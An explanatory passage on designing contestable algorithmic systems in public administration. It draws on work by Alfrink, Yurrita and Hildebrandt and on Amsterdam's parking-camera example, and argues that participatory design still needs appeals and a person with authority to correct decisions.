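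In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) argue that public bodies should plan from the start for people to challenge decisions. In their account, a contestable system is open to dispute throughout its life, and its operators monitor the challenges for signs of a wider fault. They tested their guidance in workshops with 18 practitioners, who produced ten designs. The workshops showed that practitioners can use the guidance, but did not test whether the resulting systems would correct more mistakes.

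In Amsterdam, for example, cars with cameras read number plates to find drivers who have not paid for parking. Alfrink (2024) recounts in *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* that the city realised only after introducing the system that some drivers had a good excuse, such as unloading at the kerb. The city then added a website where drivers could see the photographs and object. It also had a person check the photographs before each fine, which protects all drivers, including those who would never have complained.

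*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that people may also want to dispute a system's goal, its data or the use of automation at all, not just an output. An appeal officer handling a single case usually has no power to decide such things.

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, wants the people affected by a system to take part in designing it and to challenge the design before anyone uses it. She calls this "agonistic machine learning", after the Greek word for a contest. She proposes it because designers can always compute a person in more than one way, and each choice of data or target involves trade-offs. In the hardship office, carers might have asked why the form had no question about parents. The office could also have built a second model on the carers' assumptions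 and looked closely at every claim on which the two models disagreed.

Carers could take part only if the office thought to invite them, and no group of participants will foresee every kind of hardship. The office would still need appeals for the cases participants missed, and a person with the authority to pay the claimant, change the rule and review the refusals already sent.
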